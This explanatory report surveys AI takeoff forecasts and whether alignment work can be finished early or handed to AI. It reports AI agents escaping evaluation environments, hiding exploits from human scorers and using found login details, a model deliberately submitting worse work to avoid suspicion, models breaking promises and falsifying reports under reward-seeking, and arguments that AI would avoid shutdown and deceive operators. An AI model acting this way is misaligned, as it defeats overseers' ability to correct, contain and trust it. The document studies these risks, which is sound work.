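Most of these methods assume that automation will not speed up progress any further, so their dates could be too late. The methods are also not independent, because they rely heavily on the same few measurements from one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's.

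The February date is the least reliable. It comes from the rare model runs that matched the November figure. The model had just failed to predict the present, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why. The date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold pace in May, because runs that fit both figures accelerate less than most runs that fit only the November figure.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that the forecasts should move in this direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

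### Why Christiano now expects little warning

Christiano made the main case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, but his view has since changed. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, and said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth and no human could stop them. He thinks the chance would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

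In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He said in the lectures that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases could supply such numbers, and that any figure is someone's subjective opinion.

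He expects faster gains mainly because of the feedback loop. He expects AI to take over AI research much as it has taken over mathematics, and this could soon produce billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. A proof is easier to check than a judgement about which experiment should get a month of computing power, so the comparison with mathematics is only suggestive. In 2026, AI still did badly when testers asked it to do original AI research without help.

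The risk of takeover also depends on what goals AI systems have. Christiano argues that training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. His example is the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks the agents acted almost as they would in a takeover attempt, though they did not see humans as obstacles or try to seize control of anything larger.

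Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world ten years ago, except for the timing. But in 2018 Christiano expected a four-year doubling of world output to come first, and output is growing far too slowly for that. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027, it would arrive in an economy that still looked fairly normal, as Yudkowsky predicted. The other half of Christiano's 2018 argument has held up better, since weaker systems did come first, people use them widely, and they have already shown the faults that worry him.

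As evidence, he told his audience that the past three to six months had looked roughly like what one might expect before a disaster. That period includes AI's results in mathematics, the Hugging Face incident and METR's report. Mother Jones notes that a takeover within months remains an outlier view, and that even most people who fear one think it is more likely to be a few years away.

### Four forecasts for the end of 2028

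Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much lower chance for nearly the same event. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a similar gap between the forecasts of Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil.

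| Forecaster | Event before 2029 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI can build its successor unaided | 60 percent |
| Redwood Research | AI fully automates AI research | A little under 30 percent, up from about 15 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50 percent |
| Erdil | The same | About 20 percent |

Clark forecasts only arrival, not the speed of the loop that would follow. Hindustan Times points out that AI companies must divide their chips between research, training and paying customers, so strong demand for their products could slow the loop.

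AI models can already improve small systems by themselves. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training process of a small chatbot. Training took just over two hours, even after months of his own work on it. A week later the agent had cut this to an hour and 39 minutes by finding several ordinary adjustments that Karpathy had missed. Clark's milestone requires AI to do all the work of building a frontier model, which involves much more than this, including negotiating for access to scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

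### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In April and May, it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Like Clark's 60 percent, these forecasts don't cover how quickly AI would improve afterwards.

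Interviews with AI researchers better explain why people disagree. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed the 25 researchers who agreed, out of 182 invited, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

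Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, because of technical constraints such as too little computing power or data. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics held more varied views, and several expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, since even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

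Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Sceptics added that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that strong believers are more likely to join. The study did not collect probabilities for a common event, so its results can't be converted into a forecast to compare with the others.

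### Why are some dates twenty years apart?

Different milestones explain part of the gap. An AI could replace every AI researcher and still be a poor lawyer, so a superhuman AI researcher could arrive well before the institute's milestone. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, is about as demanding as the institute's. The institute's is stricter only in that it covers every occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate would delay its date. The larger disagreement seems to be about whether everything else follows quickly once AI automates AI research.

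Medians can also make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he gives a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Someone with a median of 2047 could likewise see a meaningful chance of a very early takeoff.

The institute polled its panel before METR's report and before most of the year's major results in mathematics. Field and colleagues interviewed their researchers even earlier, before the acceleration that METR dates to October 2025. Both groups might give earlier dates now. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. If the institute's medians also moved three years earlier, they would still be 2047 and 2044, so the timing of the poll probably does not explain most of the difference.

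Field and colleagues found their respondents partly through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and partly through recommendations, so people who took the subject seriously were more likely to be included. The forecasters who expect the earliest dates also know one another. Mother Jones mentions that Christiano is married to Cotra, who works at METR. This is a reason not to count the alarm at METR, the AI Futures Project and the Hinton Lectures as three independent pieces of evidence, though it does not make Christiano's forecast wrong. Superforecasters have better records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and that accuracy may not carry over to a technology without close precedents.

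#### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In October 2025, Karpathy thought AI agents would need another decade to work properly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that he tried new ones two months later and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Redwood Research had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were cheap and easy to check. AI now seems to manage such tasks at about 20 times the length.

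Other forecasts were too high. When the AI Futures Project checked its scenario before the November update, it estimated that AI was speeding up work by only 17 percent of the predicted amount, according to Second Thoughts. AI companies' revenue was also below the forecast then, though it later exceeded the forecast. The scenario therefore looked much too fast on one measure and then, after METR's report, five months too slow on another. Naam still thinks it is far too fast, given OpenAI's internal figures.

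Kokotajlo's earlier record is unusually good. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2021 essay in which he foresaw much of the following four years, before most people had talked to a chatbot. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. His record is a reason to take his current forecast seriously, but it mainly covers years when people did nearly all the research, so we can't tell from it how well he predicts a period when AI does the research.

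### How long would the takeoff itself last?

The few forecasts of how long a takeoff would last differ less than forecasts of when it would start. The AI Futures Project's best guess has been that AI would take about a year to go from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, though it might take as little as ten weeks or as long as several years. That range includes both hard and slow takeoffs.

Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, expects a somewhat slower rise. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he thinks AI could fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and reach superintelligence by 2032 or 2033, with four or five years of progress happening in a single year. Davidson and Houlden's simulation suggests a similar speed, with about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in one year.

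These estimates put the most likely takeoff at about one or two years, slightly longer than a hard takeoff, but they also give a hard takeoff a substantial chance. They deserve less confidence than their agreement suggests. The forecasters use similar models of research, which depend on the same uncertain returns to effort, and nobody has been able to check such a forecast against a real takeoff.

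If superintelligence arrived in January 2029 after a one-year takeoff, developers would have had a superhuman coder to study and use for safety work since January 2028. After a two-month takeoff, they would have had one only since November 2028.

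## How much safety work can be done before the systems exist?

In a two-month takeoff, developers would have to do nearly all safety work beforehand, when they had only weaker systems to test it on. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the research institute MIRI argue that developers can learn little from weaker systems about what will work on stronger ones. Other safety researchers think developers can learn a good deal from them, given enough time.

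### The argument from a single try

MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that the institute first published in February 2025, argues that developers will have to solve many of the problems of aligning superintelligence on the "first critical try". The argument has four premises:

- Developers make today's AI behave by trial and error. They see a model fail, adjust its training and test it again.
- Many of the problems that matter for superintelligence do not appear in AI that is too weak to be dangerous, so developers cannot practise on them.
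- An AI that could really take over is in a different situation from any AI in a test. If it has bad goals, its obvious strategy is to behave well until it can win, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence.
- If the first AI able to take over does so, nobody gets a second attempt.

MIRI compares testing such an AI to choosing someone for a powerful office. You would learn little about whether she would abuse power by watching her play a board game when she knows you are watching. A good theory of how behaviour in training relates to behaviour afterwards might help, but MIRI thinks researchers are nowhere near having one, and there would be only one chance to run the decisive test of that theory. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively.

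*Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* separates two claims in Yudkowsky's earlier list of dangers, *AGI Ruin*. The first is that developers get only one try, and the second is that their methods must carry over from safe conditions to very different, dangerous ones. Either problem would be manageable alone. Engineers get one try at opening a bridge, but they have usually seen similar bridges stand. Drugs that work in mice often fail in people, but researchers can try again after a failed trial. A hard takeoff makes the combination worse because developers get little time with the systems that most resemble the dangerous one.

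### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives a reason safety methods might work for years and then fail together. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to carry over to situations far outside its training but its alignment does not.

Soares first assumes that some AI will become general enough to master fields such as physics, biological engineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the Moon without evolution selecting them for rocket engineering. He then argues that ability generalises more easily than goals do. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, because the same logic underlies them all. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards what its developers want. Finally, an AI will usually achieve more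 of almost any goal if nobody switches it off, so as it gets better at pursuing goals, it has more reason to override any training to accept shutdown.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose hunger and sexual desire led them to pass on their genes. When people became clever enough to understand genes, they did not make spreading them their goal. They went on enjoying good food, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

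Soares imagines a company that trains AI in video games to follow instructions and allow shutdown, and trains it to answer moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities generalise, and it begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful. This "sharp left turn" doesn't require recursive self-improvement, so it could interrupt a takeoff that had looked slow. An intelligence explosion would still make it more dangerous, because AI could go through the turn between one round of safety tests and the next.

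The analogy with evolution is weaker than the rest of the argument. It is a single case, and Soares accepts that developers who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did. The analogy also supports a more hopeful reading, since most people who understand evolution still want food, company and children. The desires evolution gave them survived a large rise in ability, and if developers could give an AI the right desires directly, those might survive too.

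The prediction is hard to test before it matters. Soares wrote in advance that correct answers to moral questions would not count against it, and admitted that he expected little further evidence before the turn. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability with no sharp turn, but he could not specify the thresholds. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 might be such a threshold, but because nobody named it beforehand, they are weak evidence about whether he is right.

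### Would a few years with near-human AI change the conclusion?

When MIRI posted *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, Greenblatt objected to its claim that AI vastly outstrips people almost as soon as it can do a task at all. AI's slow progress through the range of human skill in chess and Go supports him. A MIRI staff member agreed that the claim was hyperbolic. Greenblatt thought the exaggeration mattered because MIRI's conclusions relied on a very fast takeoff.

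Greenblatt and his colleague Shlegeris have each put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent. They argue that if AI of roughly human ability existed for several years before superintelligence, the danger would be more obvious. Developers could also observe when such systems began to work against them, test remedies, and use the systems for safety research and for guarding more powerful ones. One estimate in the exchange was that a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely.

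One MIRI staff member doubted that anybody could predict what such a window would look like, and thought the various hopes for using it would probably fail together. In an earlier exchange with Greenblatt, MIRI's Rob Bensinger said that two and a half years would barely change his estimate, partly because developers would not know they were in a safe period. He said six years would have given him noticeably more hope.

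Yudkowsky answered that a slower takeoff leaves the basic problem in place. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Its keepers can gain plenty of experience while it is small, but what they learn still has to work the first time they face a dragon that can burn the city down. In an example with invented numbers, he supposed that 24 things change between AI that cannot take over and AI that can. Developers see early signs of 12 and imagine another 6 in advance. The last 6 surprise them, a third of their safety methods fail, and everyone dies.

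That last step assumes that every method has to work. A company might instead have three monitors, any one of which can stop the AI. If each has an independent one-in-three chance of failing, all three fail only about 4 percent of the time. If they share a weakness that the AI can exploit, the figure could be close to 33 percent. Yudkowsky's example therefore supports building safeguards that fail for different reasons, which developers can do in advance.

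Shlegeris agreed that no test can remove all the risk, but he raised a more fundamental objection. He asked why AI should start plotting against people at about the same level of ability at which it could win, which is the worst case. If it starts plotting much earlier, developers can catch it and learn which remedies work. If it starts much later, they will have AI that is more capable than they are and is not working against them.

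Takeoff speed largely determines how much time passes between AI becoming able to plot and becoming able to win. Suppose these two thresholds are two years of progress apart at today's pace. Developers then have two years to work on the problem, or about ten weeks if progress is ten times as fast. Shlegeris's objection is convincing for a gradual takeoff, but he acknowledged that very rapid progress would make the thresholds much more likely to fall close together in time.

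### Who would do the work?

The speed of takeoff also affects who works on safety, as Shlegeris argued in 2022 in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so the people who already worry about it have to do most of the alignment research. Like researchers in any other field, they see a technical problem and try to solve it.

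In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in ordinary products. Companies then work on them for commercial reasons, with far more people. Those who worry about extinction should try to predict what companies will neglect and work on that. For example, Shlegeris had come to think that companies would obviously use AI to help people check another AI's answers, at least in a simple form. The researchers who had proposed this years earlier contributed more by working out how far the idea could go than by coming up with it.

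So far, events fit his description of a slow takeoff better. Models that cheat on their tasks are a nuisance to the companies that sell them, and those companies now publish research on the problem. But a takeoff that starts slowly can still become fast. Companies might fix the faults that annoy customers and still be unprepared for faults that appear only once AI does most of the research. People choosing safety projects today therefore have a reason to prefer problems that customers haven't complained about yet.

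### What can be finished early?

Developers can do some safety work without a dangerous system, but other work requires the finished model because training shapes each network differently. Most kinds of safety work have a part that developers can do early and a part that has to wait.

| Kind of work | What people can prepare | What needs the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What the AI should aim at, and how training produces unwanted traits | Checking that the theory holds at the new level of ability |
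| Evaluation methods | Tests that researchers have tried on models with known faults | Running them, and finding out whether the model recognises them as tests |
| Security | Isolated test environments, limited access, protection against theft | Checking that they withstand a more able attacker |
| Institutions | Laws, inspectors, and agreed rules for when to stop | Deciding whether this system meets the conditions |
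| Alignment training | Methods that work on weaker models | Applying them, and confirming that they changed the AI's goals and not only its behaviour |

Security and institutions benefit most from an early start. A test environment with no route to the internet is useful whatever goals the AI inside it has. A law may take years to pass, so in a hard takeoff it would be too late to start drafting one when the warning came. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" in advance, which would include tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites.

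Alignment training is the part of safety work that depends most on the system. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* divides the task into four steps and concludes that three of them need significant scientific progress. He hopes that AI will do much of that research. If he is right, the central part of the safety work will still be unfinished when a takeoff begins.

Preparation also shortens the work that can't be done until the new model exists. If designing a test takes three weeks and running it takes two days, a company that has the design ready needs two days with the new model instead of 23. In a two-month takeoff, the test might not be run without that head start. But a test that researchers developed on weaker models is useful only if it still measures the same thing in a stronger one.

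### Do lessons from weaker models carry upward?

The most direct recent evidence concerns reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. Developers can't see the difference as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

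Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while users prefer double. The other learned the reverse. Both then wrote programs. If each copy uses the quotation marks it was taught the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

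The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. If a model learned only that the grader likes single quotation marks, it might use them because it assumed that users like them too. The researchers also had reason to keep the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model may notice that it is being tested. When they tried putting them there, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and took the users' side.

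They checked the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right target. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because that training had not fully worked.

#### Reward-seeking grew during training

Højmark and colleagues examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and smaller or uncertain on the other two. The models' preferences changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

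A further experiment tested honesty instead of code style. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
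| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The second column shows the results when OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted honesty, and the third shows them when it supposedly wanted the task finished. The late version could therefore look more honest than the early one if it thought the test rewarded honesty, but much less honest if it thought the test rewarded results. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

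The experiment is limited because OpenAI never released these versions, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The invented documents may also have influenced the models in ways that the researchers did not notice. Still, the result is a direct example of a finding about an early version that does not automatically apply to later ones. Somebody who studied only the early version would have concluded that its honesty depended little on the grader.

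It also shows why a reward-seeking model is hard to correct. Developers normally remove a bad habit by training the model on more situations in which the habit earns low reward. A model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward scores well in all of them, so training has nothing to penalise.

#### Why would such a trait spread?

Training can make a trait more common even when nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is:

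change in how common a trait is = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

For example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a coding task, and in 30 of them it edits files it should have left alone. Of those 30 attempts, 18 pass the tests, compared with 28 of the other 70. If training copied only the successful attempts, the share with improper edits would rise from 30 percent to 39 percent (18 of 46). The equation gives the same answer, since dividing the covariance (0.042) by the average reward (0.46) gives a rise of 9 percentage points. Real training takes smaller steps, but the estimates Soubki and colleagues made with their version of the equation closely matched the changes they observed in language models.

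Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. An earlier mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis.

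A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a successful strategy becomes twice as common, relative to failing ones, with every 100 tasks on which it works. Reward-seeking works on every task but starts out a thousandth as common as any trick that works on only one type. After 2,000 tasks of one type, both reward-seeking and the trick for that type have doubled 20 times, so reward-seeking is still a thousandth as common. If the 2,000 tasks are instead split evenly among 20 types, each type's trick has doubled only once, while reward-seeking has doubled 20 times and is about 500 times as common as any one trick.

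This kind of work is a good candidate for finishing early because researchers can develop the equations on small models. But they need measurements to use the equations. Developers can use the Price equation to calculate how a round of training will change a trait once they know how the trait correlates with reward in that model. They can't use it to work out what that correlation will be in a model that nobody has trained yet.

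#### Good habits may also generalise

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including tests outside the areas covered by the training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undo them. This is evidence against the strongest form of Soares's claim, that nothing pulls an AI's goals in a good direction. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence. A reward-seeking model would also do well on tests if it knew which behaviour scored well.

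Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 Anthropic experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on other graded tasks, but in ordinary conversation it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see, so a test that hid the grader would have found nothing wrong.

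### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the same kind of behaviour caused trouble outside research papers. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* describes two episodes in which OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained unauthorised control of an internal company system. Nobody had given them a way to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found one and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They worked out how the evaluation produced its answer keys, then spent days trying to hide this from human scorers.

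Two weeks later, agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using login details that one of them had found. Hindustan Times traces both episodes to training in which a program checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches it by cheating earns as much reward as an honest one.

The Hugging Face incident is somewhat encouraging for people who hope to learn from weaker systems. The agents could not take over the world, and their developer found out what they had done. Theorists had predicted for years that AI would learn to game its reward, and researchers can now study the problem in real models. Anthropic's experiment, which included a simulation of the incident, followed within weeks. MIRI's premise that many dangerous problems do not appear in weak AI is therefore false for at least one important problem.

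Less encouragingly, the problem has outlasted several generations of models. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. They also cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model got hold of a task's answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where its written reasoning never mentioned one.

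I find the second reading more important for a hard takeoff. Early warning helps only if developers fix the problem before they build the next system, and in this case they had more than a year. A fair test would be to apply a remedy that works on one model, unchanged, to the next few. If it kept working, that would be good evidence that safety methods transfer to more capable models, though none of those models would have had a real chance to take over. If each new model needed a new remedy, developers would be permanently behind in a takeoff that produced a new model every few weeks.

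### How large is the safety field?

All this early work depends on a small number of people. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical research. The technical workforce therefore grew by about 26 percent a year. These counts are rough, depend on whose work qualifies as safety research, and do not cover hiring in 2026.

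Companies that build AI have grown much faster. At the rate that Ho and Whitfill used for 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff would grow about thirteenfold in three years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the safety field, because OpenAI started small and its staff includes salespeople as well as researchers. Some of its employees also work on safety, but companies can move such people to other work or lose them. MIRI notes that OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after many resignations. Jan Leike, who led the team, said it had been badly short of resources.

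MIRI doubts that money alone would solve this, because too few people can tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one. Faster AI progress adds to the shortage. If progress doubles in speed, the field needs twice as many researchers to put the same amount of work into each advance in AI capabilities. At 26 percent growth a year, the field would take three years to double.

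## Could AI do the remaining safety work during the takeoff?

The safety field takes about three years to double its staff, but a company with AI that can do research could add the equivalent of thousands of researchers in days. If AI speeds up research in general, it should speed up safety research too. Before a takeoff, developers would then have to finish only enough safety work to trust AI with the rest. Good similarly hoped in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to control it. Today's plans start with less capable AI, about as good as the best human safety researchers.

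### From Superalignment to current plans

The best-known programme of this kind was Superalignment, the short-lived OpenAI team that Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then run it using large amounts of computing power.

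Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike soon joined Anthropic. Superalignment ended before it had an automated researcher to test, so its failure is better evidence of how companies treat such teams than of whether AI can do alignment research.

Other researchers kept the plan. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a typical version. Developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, then confirm that these agents are not scheming (secretly pursuing their own goal). The agents help establish whether the next generation is safe, and each generation takes over more of the research. Once AI is better than people at every relevant task, people hand it the main responsibility.

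The hope is that each generation of AI will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that the older one can do the research needed to align the newer one. But this requires every handover to succeed. If each had a 5 percent chance of letting a scheming model through, the chance of at least one getting through in ten handovers would be about 40 percent. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could then deliberately corrupt all its successors.

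Anthropic has tested parts of this plan with its Claude models, and OpenAI's staff already use the company's models for safety research. But OpenAI does not seem to think this will be enough at the present pace. It wrote in September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

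### An example with two research speeds

Suppose that at today's pace, the safety work for a dangerous system would take 10 years and building the system would take 6. If AI begins to help after year 2, developers still have 8 years' worth of safety work and 4 years' worth of capabilities work left at that point.

If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the system arrives 0.4 years later. Safety researchers do 4 years' worth of work in that time, which brings their total to 6 of the 10 years' worth needed. They can do the remaining 4 years' worth in a pause of 0.4 years. If AI makes safety research only three times as fast, they do 1.2 years' worth before the system arrives, which brings their total to 3.2, and the pause must last about 2.3 years.

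| Speed of safety research, if capabilities research is 10 times as fast | Years' worth of safety work complete when the system arrives | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times today's | 10 | None |
| 10 times | 6 | 0.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.2 | 2.3 years |
| Same as today's | 2.4 | 7.6 years |

Without help from AI, the system would arrive in year 6, safety researchers would again have done 6 of the 10 years' work, and the pause would last 4 years. An equal speed-up makes the pause much shorter but does not increase the share of the work that is ready in time. To avoid a pause, safety research would have to speed up twice as much as capabilities research, because it has twice as much work left. If AI made safety research less than about 1.8 times as fast, the pause would have to be longer than the 4 years needed without AI.

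These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many years of safety work remain. The example also assumes that somebody can arrange the pause and that the AI's safety research is correct.

### When would the research be trustworthy?

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the most detailed answer. It focuses on what Leike had called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith considers this a better target than an aligned superintelligence because anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align this weaker system, and people might be able to align the weaker system even if they couldn't align a superintelligence.

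He also expects that an AI able to escape human control could do alignment research at the level of top experts. AI capable of this research should therefore exist for some period before a loss of control. He does not say how long that period would be, and in a hard takeoff it could last only weeks.

Carlsmith sets three conditions:

- People can evaluate the research well enough to tell good work from bad.
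- The AI does not scheme to undermine the research, or people find a way to get good work safely from an AI that does.
- The developer provides enough time, data, computing power and staff. By Leike's account, Superalignment had trouble with this one.

People usually evaluate research by examining both the work itself and whoever produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that the suspect could invent such a story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. An AI's research paper likewise becomes weaker evidence for its conclusions as the AI gets better at writing convincing papers, unless people also have evidence that the AI is trying to get the right answer.

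Developers can gather some of that evidence by studying how AI behaves as tasks get harder. Suppose they can check answers to physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train an AI on difficulty 1 and see whether it does well on difficulty 2. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on difficulty 3. A scheming AI could pass this test on purpose, so the method works only if people can detect or prevent scheming in some other way.

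How hard it is to evaluate alignment research also depends on the kind of research.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | They look at whether the score went up | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Experimental science | They compare the results with other data and test new predictions | Finding out whether a model fakes good behaviour during training |
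| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. People have a good record of judging experimental science, and experiments on AI models run at computer speed and often need less computing power than capabilities research. He worries more about conceptual research, where human experts disagree for decades.

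His solution is to automate the experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. They could then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory directly, can use the AI to reach the same results. A technique that worked there might also help safety researchers judge arguments they could not have produced themselves.

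Carlsmith accepts that even the first safety assessment requires some conceptual judgement, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without a major conceptual advance. Bowkis and colleagues expect the plan to go wrong at this step.

### Why safety research might speed up less

Capabilities researchers train a model, measure its performance, change the training and try again. But alignment researchers can't release a dangerous AI to see whether it does harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and models with deliberate flaws, and judge what the results imply about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and that AI will make the errors harder to find.

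Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so it discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Copies of one AI are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the tenth paper does not reduce that chance, and anyone who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident. In the example with two research speeds, developers could believe they had done all 10 years' worth of safety work when some of it was wrong, even if no AI was scheming.

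A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. People can ultimately judge capabilities progress by revenue or by the production of chips and electricity, the commenter says, but they can judge alignment only by their own fallible opinion. Capabilities researchers can also try again after a project fails.

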